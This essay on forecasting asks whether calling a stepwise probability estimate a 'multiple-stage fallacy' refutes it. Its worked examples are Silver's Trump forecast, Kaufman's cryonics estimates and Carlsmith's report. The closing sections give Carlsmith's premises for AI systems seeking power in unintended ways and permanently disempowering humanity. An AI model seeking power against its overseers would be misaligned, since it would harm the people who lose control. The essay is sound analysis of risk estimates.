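# Is the "multiple-stage fallacy" a fully general counterargument?

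## What the charge says and what "fully general" means

The term "multiple-stage fallacy" describes one way of reaching a probability that is too low. A forecaster lists the stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies these to get a small number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, coined the term in 2016. People who argue over forecasts, especially of unprecedented events, now use it against low estimates reached by multiplying. Others complain that it can be applied to every such estimate, good or bad, and so refutes none of them. They call an objection like that a "fully general counterargument", a phrase that also comes from Yudkowsky.

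### Multiplying stages

Suppose a woman has to be at a meeting in another town by noon and must change trains on the way. She reckons that her first train reaches the junction on time on 60% of days. When it does, she gets across to the other platform in time 80% of the time. When both of those go right, the second train arrives before noon 75% of the time. She multiplies 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 and gets 0.36, a little better than one chance in three. That is a stepwise estimate, and the arithmetic behind it is the chain rule of probability:

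P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P( ) is the probability of whatever is inside the brackets. Here A is the first train arriving on time, B is her making the connection, and C is the second train arriving before noon. P(B given A) is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of B counting only the days on which A happens. The rule is a theorem that holds for any events, however much they depend on one another, and it extends to any number of stages as long as each new factor is conditional on all the earlier ones.

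The word "given" matters because when the first train is punctual, the whole network is probably running well, so the second train is more likely than usual to be punctual too. If the second train is punctual on only 60% of all days and she uses that figure, she gets 0.288, which is too low. Unconditional probabilities give the right product only when the events are independent, meaning that one event happening doesn't change the chances of the others.

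The product is also the probability that A, B and C *all* happen, which can differ from the probability that she will be at the meeting by noon. If a taxi from the junction still gets her there on a quarter of the days when her first train is late, that adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and her chance is 0.46. The taxi is an unlisted route, a way for the outcome to happen although one of the listed stages did not.

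### The error that multiplying is supposed to cure

People judge combinations of events badly when they go by feel, which is a large part of why careful forecasters break outcomes into stages. The classic evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student and anti-nuclear demonstrator, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake, rating "A and B" as more probable than B alone, the conjunction fallacy.

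Experts made the same error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The invasion gave a plausible reason for the suspension and so made it easier to believe, although adding a detail can't make the whole more probable.

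Writing the invasion down as a stage with its own probability makes it clear that the invasion lowers the probability of the whole scenario. But a stepwise estimate does not correct another bias that Tversky and Kahneman noted. Thinking in scenarios makes an outcome at the end of a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A list of stages is also a chain, so someone who draws up a list can forget the taxi as easily as someone who tells a story.

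Yudkowsky earlier called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because he thought people who had learned to guard against the conjunction fallacy would overcorrect.

### Yudkowsky's definition and the errors behind it

His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He explained that a 50% chance at each stage gives 2% overall (0.5⁶ is 1/64, or about 1.6%), in a passage that the political blog Hot Air reposted as *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015).

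Yudkowsky's definition is preserved on the *Multiple stage fallacy* page of Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed heavily. Someone commits the fallacy by listing stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying these to get a small number. The alleged problem is that anyone can do this to almost any proposition, "including things that actually happen". He then names three errors that usually cause the problem and adds a point about two of them.

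One error is to multiply absolute probabilities where the chain rule calls for conditional ones. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two, while Trump was at 75% in prediction markets. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 in the spring delegate count, and had not imagined what he would believe about Trump after watching him win all winter. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky says that knowing the rule is not enough, because people revise their views much less when they merely suppose a surprising success than when they see one. He offers no experiment for this, but tentatively suggests it may be a sort of reverse hindsight bias.

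This error changes the 2% less than one might expect. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and put 75% on the last two together, his total would have risen from 1.6% to 4.7%. To keep his total with that 75%, he would have needed about 38% for each of the first four. Either correction leaves Trump a long shot in August 2015, and Yudkowsky grants that a low advance probability may not have been wrong. He objects to the numbers for the late stages. The market is an imperfect check even on those, since traders in March knew not only that Trump had got through four stages but also by how much he had won and who was left in the race.

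Another error is to overlook unlisted routes. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to win the sixth. Alternatively, the endgame could be described as a stage that Trump was almost sure to pass once he had the delegates, in which case the error was that 50% was much too low a conditional probability. Which description fits depends on how the forecaster worded the stage.

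People also shy away from probabilities near 100%, and the error compounds over a long list of stages. Ten stages that each deserve 95% give a product of 60%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80% for each gets 11%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. The market's 75% in late March must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without a market price as support, a forecaster who wrote down the 90% would have sounded reckless. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

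Splitting a stage does not by itself change the overall estimate. The traveller could divide "the first train arrives on time", which she gave 0.6, into "it leaves on time" and "it then keeps to the timetable". If she gives these 0.8 and 0.75, their product is still 0.6. But if she gives each 0.7, the product is 0.49, and her estimated chance of making the meeting drops from 36% to 29% even though she has learned nothing new about the trains.

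People who use the method accept that this can happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through a many-step argument to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI. He concedes that a general reluctance to assign very high probabilities would lower the result with every extra premise. He refers readers to Yudkowsky and to a 2016 discussion by Jeff Kaufman, who had published his own stepwise estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Carlsmith kept the method and tried, "hazily" as he puts it, to allow for the bias.

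Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology" and advises against ever using it, because even Silver could not get away with it. This is a much stronger claim than the list of errors, and one famous miss is weak evidence for it. Silver diagnosed the problem differently. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reported that Silver thought the biggest problem with his early forecasts was that they were "subjective odds" presented as percentages, with no formal statistical model underneath. Silver also thought the historical data were too sparse to support a model. A forecaster can present subjective odds as percentages just as easily when estimating one number as when estimating six.

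Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "fallacy" for judgments that most people who made them would, after an explanation, agree were real conceptual errors they should have known to avoid. The Linda problem fits this definition, because ranking a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts contradicts a theorem. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid under probability theory, so it isn't a fallacy in this sense. Arbital uses the word more loosely, to assert that people shouldn't think in a certain way. The term "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore combines advice about method with a hypothesis about the mistakes forecasters tend to make, and neither identifies a mistake in any particular estimate.

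### "Fully general"

Yudkowsky had described this kind of gap nine years earlier in his essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He recalls telling his mother that experts who claim to be 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, and quickly adding that she should apply this to herself too. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who had learned about overconfidence used it to dismiss experts, then made a shaky extrapolation of his own. Yudkowsky warned him about disconfirmation bias, the habit of working harder to find flaws in arguments one dislikes, and about clever people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being such a "sophisticated arguer" without pointing to any particular flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky wrote that the man had acquired another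 "Fully General Counterargument".

The bias in that story is real, and some people do argue that way. But the accusation was empty because the man could have made it in the same words whatever Yudkowsky had said. The usual short definition, from the entry *Fully general counterargument* on the forum LessWrong, is an argument that someone can use to discount any conclusion they dislike, and so avoid changing their mind when new evidence comes in.

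One can put this in terms of evidence. Suppose a reader wonders whether some low stepwise estimate is *far* too low, and a critic objects to it. How far the objection should move the reader depends on a ratio:

odds after the objection = odds before × P(objection given a bad estimate) / P(objection given a good estimate)

Suppose a reader thinks a low stepwise estimate has a 40% chance of being bad, which is odds of 2 to 3. If a critic says "multiple-stage fallacy" to nine in ten such estimates, whatever their quality, the objection is as likely for a bad estimate as for a good one. The ratio of those likelihoods is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the reader should stay at 40%. Now suppose another critic first looks for things like a missing taxi, and ends up objecting to 60% of the bad estimates and 20% of the good ones. The ratio is 3, the odds become 2 to 1, and the reader should go to about 67%. Both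 critics may use the same words, so whether an objection is fully general in the sense that matters depends at least as much on when people raise it as on its content.

Commenters under LessWrong's *List of fully general counterarguments* point out that some of these objections are good when they are true of the case at hand. One commenter suggests answering a false accusation by explaining why it is false. They also discuss whether "you are using a fully general counterargument" belongs on the list. It can certainly be used that way. Someone who answers every mention of the multiple-stage fallacy with "that's fully general", without asking what the critic noticed, is doing what the man in Yudkowsky's story did.

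The label is narrower than his accusation, though. At most, it can be used against any forecast that multiplies the probabilities of several stages and gets a low product. Yudkowsky makes the same accusation against those forecasts, that they give the same answer whatever the facts are. If a person can list enough stages to make anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen, then a low product is as likely for a true proposition as for a false one, and it should not change anyone's mind.

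The traveller in the earlier example tells a friend that she has a 36% chance of being at her meeting by noon. The friend looks at her three numbers and says "multiple-stage fallacy". He hasn't mentioned the taxi, asked whether 75% was her figure for the second train on good days or on all days, or suggested that 80% is too low for a short walk between platforms. So far, he hasn't shown that any of her numbers is wrong.

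## Why the label alone does not refute a low estimate

The traveller can reply that her friend could have said the same about any journey. Written out as an argument, her complaint goes like this:

1. Anyone can describe any outcome as a series of stages.
2. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the stage probabilities are right, their product is the right probability for all the stages happening.
3. Accurate estimates and badly low ones can therefore both consist of listed stages multiplied together.
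4. Someone who says only "multiple-stage fallacy" has pointed out only that the estimate consists of listed stages multiplied together.
5. So nobody can tell from the label alone whether the estimate is accurate.

Premise 1 looks safe, because some list of necessary steps always exists. For a shop to open tomorrow, the manager has to wake up, get to the shop and find that her key still works. If an assistant also has a key, the list needs rewording ("somebody with a key turns up").

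A card example supports premise 3. The chance that six cards dealt from a shuffled ordinary pack are all spades is 13/52 × 12/51 × 11/50 × 10/49 × 9/48 × 8/47, or about 1 in 11,900. Each factor is conditional on the earlier cards, and the six cards can't all be spades in any other way, so the number is tiny because the event is rare. Nobody would call this calculation a fallacy. A defender of the label can fairly reply that it's meant for messy forecasts where people guess the numbers. But then the cards differ from Silver's forecast in how good the six numbers are, and a critic has to examine the numbers to judge that.

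A defender could also attack the step from 4 to 5. If stepwise estimates usually come out too low, then the fact that an estimate is stepwise is some evidence against it. I think this is correct as probability, but the label itself adds little. The traveller showed her friend three numbers being multiplied, so he knew the estimate was stepwise before he said anything. A listener could learn something from the label only if they had not already heard that such estimates tend to run low.

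Even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody should use the method at all, the label alone doesn't show that a low estimate is wrong. On his view a low product is no evidence, so a reader should keep whatever she believed before she saw it. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is stuck at 5°C is no reason to think the room is warm. To argue for a higher probability, the critic needs to identify a stage that deserves a bigger number or a missing route, or give good evidence of how far such estimates usually fall short.

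Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokingly made the same complaint by defining the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the mistaken idea that the chain rule of probability is false. He thinks Yudkowsky was describing real mistakes, but that too many LessWrong readers skipped the explanation and just adopted the name.

Byrnes was commenting on an imaginary dialogue in which a pessimist about AI argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems can overpower people, and that humans won't get all of them right the first time. The other character asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, since even a 95% chance of solving each of 24 independent problems gives only a 29% chance of solving them all. Byrnes would not say whether it was without knowing more about how the developers train the system, but he thought their track record would matter. A team that fixed problems A,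 B and C only after each had appeared is less likely to prevent problem D than a team that prevented all three.

So conditioning can lower a later stage's probability as well as raise it. In the card example, each spade drawn leaves fewer in the pack. A careless forecaster who used 1/4 for all six draws would get 1 in 4,096, which is nearly three times too high.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

In the 2016 post that named the fallacy, Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. He supported the label with specific objections, saying that Kaufman had multiplied absolute probabilities, overlooked other routes, and invited readers to give every stage a middling number. Kaufman could check and answer each objection.

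Kaufman made the estimate in 2011, in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, while deciding whether to sign up for cryonics at about $300 a year. People had told him the odds were one in two, or less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He would pay at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, so $300 was worth it only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33. He then listed 31 ways to fail, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to revive him, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Gwern, a writer who has collected such estimates, lists Kaufman's result as 0.2%, which is lower than most of the others. The economist Robin Hanson got about 6%, and the 1,100 respondents to a 2012 LessWrong survey averaged 18%.

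In December 2012, Kaufman put a shorter list of 24 questions to five other people on a bus back from New York. His *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports the results. It also gives each person's answer on whether current freezing methods preserve too little of the brain, the question on which Kaufman differed most from the others.

| Person | Chance of revival | Chance that freezing preserves too little |
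|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 65% | 0% |
| Jim | 20% | 35% |
| Mick | 11% | 15% |
| Julia | 4% | 60% |
| Ben | 2% | 33% |
| Jeff Kaufman | about 1 in 1,500 | 95% |

People who estimated the same 24 stages reached overall probabilities as far apart as 65% and 0.07%. To reach 65%, Kelly must have given the stages an average of about 98% each, so a long list doesn't force everyone towards zero. The answers aren't independent, because people shared them aloud after each question, and one of the group later said they had anchored on one another. But anchoring should pull answers together, and these still differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

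Kaufman's 95% came from a LessWrong comment by a neuroscientist who specialised in synapses and argued that freezing distorts synaptic membranes, destroying information about how strongly brain cells are connected. Responding under Kaufman's post, Yudkowsky called the list a bias-manipulating "unpacking" trick, and said he could equally make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and splitting up the paths to success. He also said the neuroscientist didn't understand the information-theoretic criterion of death, under which a person is gone only if nobody could work out, even in principle, what the brain was like from what remains of it.

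His remark about the neuroscientist is much more useful than his complaint about unpacking, because it concerns one stage and anyone who knows some biology can look into it. If it persuaded Kaufman to adopt Julia's 60%, his total would rise eightfold, to about 1 in 190. The unpacking complaint also applies to Kelly's 65%, since she used the same list, and it gives no reason to prefer one number in the table to another.

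An earlier correction worked the same way. Kaufman gave a 40% chance that the cryonics company would accidentally let him thaw. A reader pointed out that frozen bodies stay cold long enough to survive an interruption, and Kaufman cut the figure to 5%. That raised his overall estimate by more than half.

### Kaufman's answers

Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), first addresses the accusation that he multiplied absolute probabilities. He had used conditional ones, and a footnote to the 2011 estimate says that each assumes nothing earlier has gone wrong. For example, his figure for the company going out of business is the chance that it folds given that society has survived. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed this because it was in a footnote.

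Kaufman conceded more on Yudkowsky's related point, that people who know they should condition on earlier successes still don't revise their views enough. He had tried to condition on them, giving a low probability to "it is too expensive to run me in simulation" because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine having watched all the earlier stages succeed, and he called this a real downside of the method.

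Some people, including Kaufman, say that their numbers are conditional. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in a dispute over AI risk that telling yourself you're conditioning doesn't remove the danger of committing the fallacy. AronT's *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) offers a reason. Suppose a trader loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. She should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even though she has learned nothing about Boeing, because she has learned that other people's judgment is better than hers. Likewise, a pessimist about cryonics who imagines twenty hurdles cleared should start to trust the optimists about the next one.

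I think this is the best argument against Kaufman's numbers, but his estimates would have to rise a lot. He gives bad preservation a 95% probability, which leaves a 5% chance of getting past that stage. The other 23 stages multiply to about 1 in 75, an average of 83% each. To reach his threshold of 1 in 33 without changing the 95%, they would have to multiply to about 60%, an average of nearly 98% each. Proper conditioning might raise them that far, but somebody would have to go through the stages and explain why.

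Kaufman asked what route to revival Yudkowsky thought he had left out. His estimate had assumed revival as a computer simulation. The obvious alternative was reviving the frozen body, which he gave less than a 0.1% chance of success because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. If that figure covers the whole route, adding it could more than double his total of 0.07%. If it covers only the toxicity, as his wording suggests, the route's chance is lower still because the other steps could also fail. Either way, his total stays far below 3%, so the route doesn't affect his decision.

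The accusation about middling numbers had some basis. Kaufman's first version had so many "other" entries that together they gave him a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons, which cut his total to a quarter. He says he had fixed this by the 2012 version, which has one "other". His total still fell, from 0.2% to 0.07%, partly because the neuroscientist had made him more pessimistic about preservation. Yudkowsky had linked to the 2011 page, and Kaufman added a pointer there to the newer version only on 16 March 2016, the day before his reply appeared.

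Yudkowsky had warned that motivated sceptics add stages. Kaufman answered that he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had come out high enough. The 2011 page sets out that threshold and how he arrived at it. This is a decent answer about his motives, but someone who hopes for a high estimate can still get the numbers wrong.

He also defended the method in general. Thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy (the habit of expecting one's own projects to go more smoothly than they do), and businesses routinely estimate sales this way. Suppose 1% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, 20% of those put the product in their basket, and 30% of those pay. Multiplying these rates gives 0.06%, or 60 sales from 100,000 viewers, which is tiny but correct. Kaufman says such estimates beat guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures.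 However, a shop can measure each rate on customers who have completed the earlier steps, so its rates are already conditional on those steps. Kaufman had to guess the rates for his final stages, because nobody has yet been revived from cryonic storage.

### "At least a 90% chance"

One commenter under AronT's post tried to turn the label into a general rule. The commenter wrote that if you break an outcome into six or more stages and multiply to get a tiny number, there is at least a 90% chance that you have severely underestimated its probability. The comment was aimed at an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%.

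The commenter gives a very good forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage. Later stages are harder to judge because they are conditional on more events, so the commenter lowers the chances for these to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083, so the commenter concludes that the forecaster has only an 8% chance of having built a correct model.

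The 8% is itself a small product of six estimated probabilities, so by the commenter's rule there is at least a 90% chance that it is severely too low. This removes the only support offered for the rule but doesn't prove the rule false, since a bad derivation can lead to a true conclusion.

The commenter may also have made one of the mistakes the label is supposed to warn about. The chance of judging each later stage well ought to be conditional on having judged the earlier ones well, and a forecaster who has judged five stages well is probably a good forecaster. If anyone who avoids underestimating the hardest stage also avoids underestimating the easier ones, the chance of avoiding it at every stage is the same as at the hardest stage, 50%.

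Even a correct 8% wouldn't support the conclusion, because it is the chance that *no* stage is too low, and a product can be accurate or too high when some of its stages are too low. Suppose a forecaster errs on all six stages by the same factor, and each error is independently as likely to be too high as too low. At least one stage will be too low 98% of the time (63/64), but the product will be too low only when the low stages outnumber the high ones, which happens 34% of the time. It will be too high equally often, and in the other 31% of cases the errors will cancel exactly.

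The calculation also doesn't show how large the errors are. If Silver had written 50% for one stage that deserved 51%, and his other five stages were right, his total would be 1.56% instead of 1.59%. To conclude that the total is severely too low, the commenter needs the errors to be large and mostly downward. It's plausible that later stages are harder to judge, but that would make the errors bigger without necessarily making them downward. The six-spades estimate also fits the commenter's description, with six stages and a tiny result, and it is exactly right.

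### The fallacy fork

*The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) gives a more general account of why labels like this one go wrong. It describes a dilemma, the "Fallacy Fork", for anyone who wants to name a type of bad argument. A strict definition picks out arguments that are clearly invalid but that real people hardly ever make, while a definition loose enough to fit what people do say also fits many reasonable arguments.

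One of their examples is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, or "after this, therefore because of this". Hardly anyone believes that one event must have caused another merely because it came first. People do often suspect a cause for that reason, as when a woman eats a wild mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. Whether she is right to blame it depends on facts that no definition of the fallacy mentions, such as whether she is on a plane and prone to airsickness.

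The multiple-stage fallacy fits this pattern well. Strictly defined, it means multiplying absolute probabilities for events that depend on one another, or counting a stage as required when it isn't. Both are real errors, but forecasters who have thought about the matter seldom make them openly. Kaufman addressed the issue in a footnote, and Silver knew the rule. The fallacy is also defined loosely as listing stages, multiplying their probabilities, and getting a low number. That is common, and it includes the six spades and the shop's sales forecast.

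A critic who switches between the definitions can quickly show that an estimate fits the loose one, and listeners who hear the word "fallacy" then assume that the forecaster has made the strict kind of error. AronT thinks that the method gives systematically low answers, but warns against treating the word as a verdict and notes that even very good forecasters use the method by default. Another commenter on LessWrong had long wondered why it was a fallacy, beyond people somehow getting it wrong in practice, since multiplying probabilities seemed to be the only way to reason about anything complicated. The explanation that finally made sense to this commenter was that people are reluctant to write down extreme probabilities, which is a specific mistake that one can look for in an estimate.

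I wouldn't accept all of the fallacy fork, because critics dispute its claim that people rarely make strict errors. In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?*, Novella (2017) strongly disagreed with Boudry's proposal to abandon the idea of informal fallacies, and Boudry reports that Novella told him to spend more time "in the trenches" with active sceptics. Boudry and his co-authors also doubt the conjunction fallacy, citing research suggesting that people in the Linda experiment took "bank teller" in its conversational sense, perhaps as a teller who isn't a feminist. That can't easily explain the Istanbul result, where each group of experts saw only one of the two questions and so had nothing to contrast it with. Professional forecasters do sometimes make clear probability errors, then, and some probably multiply absolute probabilities too. But a critic still has to show that a particular forecaster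 did so in the estimate being criticised.

The best defence of the label is that names for common mistakes save time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fallacy labels an efficient way to communicate criticism. A reader commenting on *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a later essay by Boudry in the magazine Persuasion, pointed out that people constantly overstate what a correlation shows, even if they break no rule of formal logic, so "correlation is not causation" is often a reminder worth giving. If forecasters do tend to go too low when they multiply probabilities, Yudkowsky's label could likewise remind them to watch for this in their own numbers and remind readers what to check. Harms uses it roughly this way. He abbreviates it to "MSF" throughout a long reply to another writer's estimate, but he first sets out Yudkowsky's three errors, and he accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes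 good.

Boudry writes in his essay that he used to have his students look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates, but gave up after a few years because they "hurled labels and considered the job done". Most of the fallacies they found didn't survive a closer look.

"Multiple-stage fallacy" is also less useful as shorthand than "correlation is not causation". Someone who hears the latter knows to look for another explanation of the correlation, but "multiple-stage fallacy" could refer to any of several unrelated mistakes, each of which needs a different check. A critic with a specific mistake in mind could name it, as the traveller's friend could mention the taxi.

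## When a critic may object without naming a stage

It is usually fair for a forecaster accused of the multiple-stage fallacy to ask which stage's probability is too low, because a critic who has found a mistake can point to it. But the overall probability can be far too low even when no single stage is badly wrong. A critic can also have good evidence that the overall probability is too low without knowing where the mistake is. In either case, the objection can be valid even though the critic can't name a stage.

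### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose a forecaster lists six stages and gives each an 80% probability, when the right figure for each is 90%. He multiplies them and gets 26%, but the right answer is 53%. No stage is off by more than ten points, yet his final estimate is about half the right one. This spread-out error gets worse as the list gets longer.

| Number of stages | Total at 80% each | Total at 90% each | Right total ÷ his total |
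|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12% | 10.5 |

Suppose someone multiplies six stages at 80% each and gets 26%. A critic who disputes the stages one at a time will make little progress with him. If she persuades him to raise one stage to 90%, his total rises only to 29%, and he can fairly call that a quibble. He can say the same about each of the other five stages.

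She also couldn't prove her point about any single stage. An event either happens or doesn't, so it takes many forecasts to tell whether 80% or 90% is more accurate. If he has given 80% to a hundred past events and 90 of them happened, the events he rates at 80% probably happen about 90% of the time, because a forecaster whose 80% is accurate would see 90 or more successes less than 1% of the time. That record is a good reason to raise his estimates for all six stages a little, but it doesn't show which estimate is furthest off.

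The same arithmetic can also make an estimate too high. A forecaster who assigns 90% to each of six stages when 80% is right gets 53% instead of 26%. If his errors are random, they mostly cancel. So a critic who claims the error is spread across the stages has to give a reason from outside the table why the errors all go the same way.

One reason a critic may object without naming a stage is that people are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100%. This reluctance lowers the estimates for stages that deserve 95%, but not for stages that deserve 50%. A critic who relies on it should therefore be ready to say roughly how many of the stages she thinks are close to certain, even if she can't say exactly what probability each deserves.

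### Arguing from the total

The traveller in the earlier example calculated a 36% chance of reaching her meeting by noon. Suppose her friend has made the same journey 40 times, and his records show that he arrived by noon on 30 of them. He doesn't know which of her three numbers is wrong, but if his journeys were like hers, either at least one number is too low or she has left out a route. Similarly, an accountant whose books don't match the cash in the till knows there is a wrong entry before she finds it.

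The diary's 30 successes in 40 trips are about 300,000 times more likely if the true chance is 75% than if it is 36%. The traveller should therefore abandon her 36% estimate straight away and look for the mistake afterwards.

This works because the friend got his 75% by counting on-time arrivals, not by estimating trains and connections. If her 36% had been right, he would have counted about 14 in his 40 trips. With only two trips, both on time, the likelihood ratio would be about 4, which is some evidence for his figure but wouldn't settle the matter. If the railway has changed its timetable since he kept the diary, even 40 trips might not help much.

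Suppose instead that he has no diary and just feels that people generally make this sort of connection. He can still argue that the outcome is likely, so her probability for some stage must be too low. That argument is valid, but they disagree about its premise. The traveller can argue just as validly that her probabilities are about right, so his feeling must be too optimistic. They can only settle it by asking whether the total or the stages have better support, and his feeling probably comes from the same general knowledge of trains that she used for her stages. She might treat it as a second opinion and adjust her estimate a little, but it doesn't show that she made a mistake.

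An unprecedented event has no track record, so a critic has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a market price, the views of people who have studied the question, or a simpler, more direct argument for the conclusion. A 2021 dispute over the risk from AI was mainly about whether such evidence can justify rejecting a careful stepwise estimate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he worked. He wanted to estimate the chance that people would lose control of AI systems by 2070, with catastrophic results. He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS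 systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
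| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He stressed that his central estimate was unstable, moving between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

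He also listed three worries about multiplying many premises, which correspond to the three errors that Yudkowsky named, and he accepted that unlisted routes make the product strictly a lower bound. But he pointed out that a forecaster who uses very few premises, or just guesses the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen, so showing that multiplying many premises is open to bias doesn't show that these other methods are better.

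To guard against these biases, he redid the estimate with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible and 35% to their being difficult to make safe, a little lower than before because he no longer assumed strong incentives to build them. He gave 20% to the systems then causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%.

If the length of the list had been lowering Carlsmith's estimate, we would expect the shorter list to give a higher one. But this was a weak test, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions. He said he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and doubted the exercise did much to remove bias. A better test would use two groups of people, each shown only one of the lists.

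### Bensinger's objection

The dispute began in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing his report. Two days after the post, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that putting 5% on a catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". The world looked to him like one in which a catastrophe happens, at least if he extrapolated naively and nothing surprising came up.

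He then wrote that if the answer to a question is X, a careful study of it shouldn't end in 94% confidence that the answer is not X. He thought ordinary mistakes couldn't explain an error that large, so there had to be some mistake in the methodology.

In a second comment, eight minutes later, he gave a good reply to his first. Someone can study an urn containing balls of seventeen colours for months and correctly conclude that the next ball probably won't be magenta. If it then turns out to be magenta, the study wasn't faulty. So when a careful person gives a low probability to something that happens, that doesn't by itself show that the method was bad. Bensinger's claim about method needs further evidence that catastrophe was likely.

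He also worried that there was "possibly something rude" about rejecting a careful analysis because its conclusion seemed too wrong, without offering an equally detailed alternative or addressing specific premises. He named the multiple-stage fallacy as his "initial guess as to a methodological crux" of their disagreement, which is a more modest use of the label than most. He needed evidence for a higher total, and the thread contains three candidates.

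The first was his impression of how the world looks. He asked what else one would expect to see if catastrophe from AI were likely, and why anyone was confident of a low probability if the answer was "nothing". Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. If Bob is about to be right, the world looks just as it does now, but we should still expect him to be wrong. So the present being compatible with a coming catastrophe is evidence for one only if the present would look different without one coming.

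Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took Bensinger's question literally and listed things he would have expected to see. If people were much worse at coordinating, for example, there might have been a nuclear war after the Second World War, and aeroplanes would crash far more often. These examples bear on whether people could cooperate to prevent a disaster, which is part of Carlsmith's argument. They are modest evidence at best, because coordinating over AI might be much harder than coordinating over aeroplanes, but Shah did identify observations that would have been different if people coordinated worse.

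As his second piece of evidence, Bensinger quoted an essay by Yudkowsky on the physicist Enrico Fermi. In the 1930s, Fermi called it a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%, that uranium would emit neutrons when it split and so make a chain reaction possible. Yudkowsky argued that Fermi had no physical reason to put the probability so low, because the facts already known would lead one to expect a chain reaction. This is a legitimate objection to the overall estimate because it relies on known physics, and it doesn't require anyone to find the step where Fermi went wrong. But Yudkowsky was writing after chain reactions had proved possible, and someone could just as easily collect plausible extrapolations that failed. The example shows that people can give mistakenly low estimates without good reason. Bensinger and Carlsmith disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe is a similarly direct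 extrapolation.

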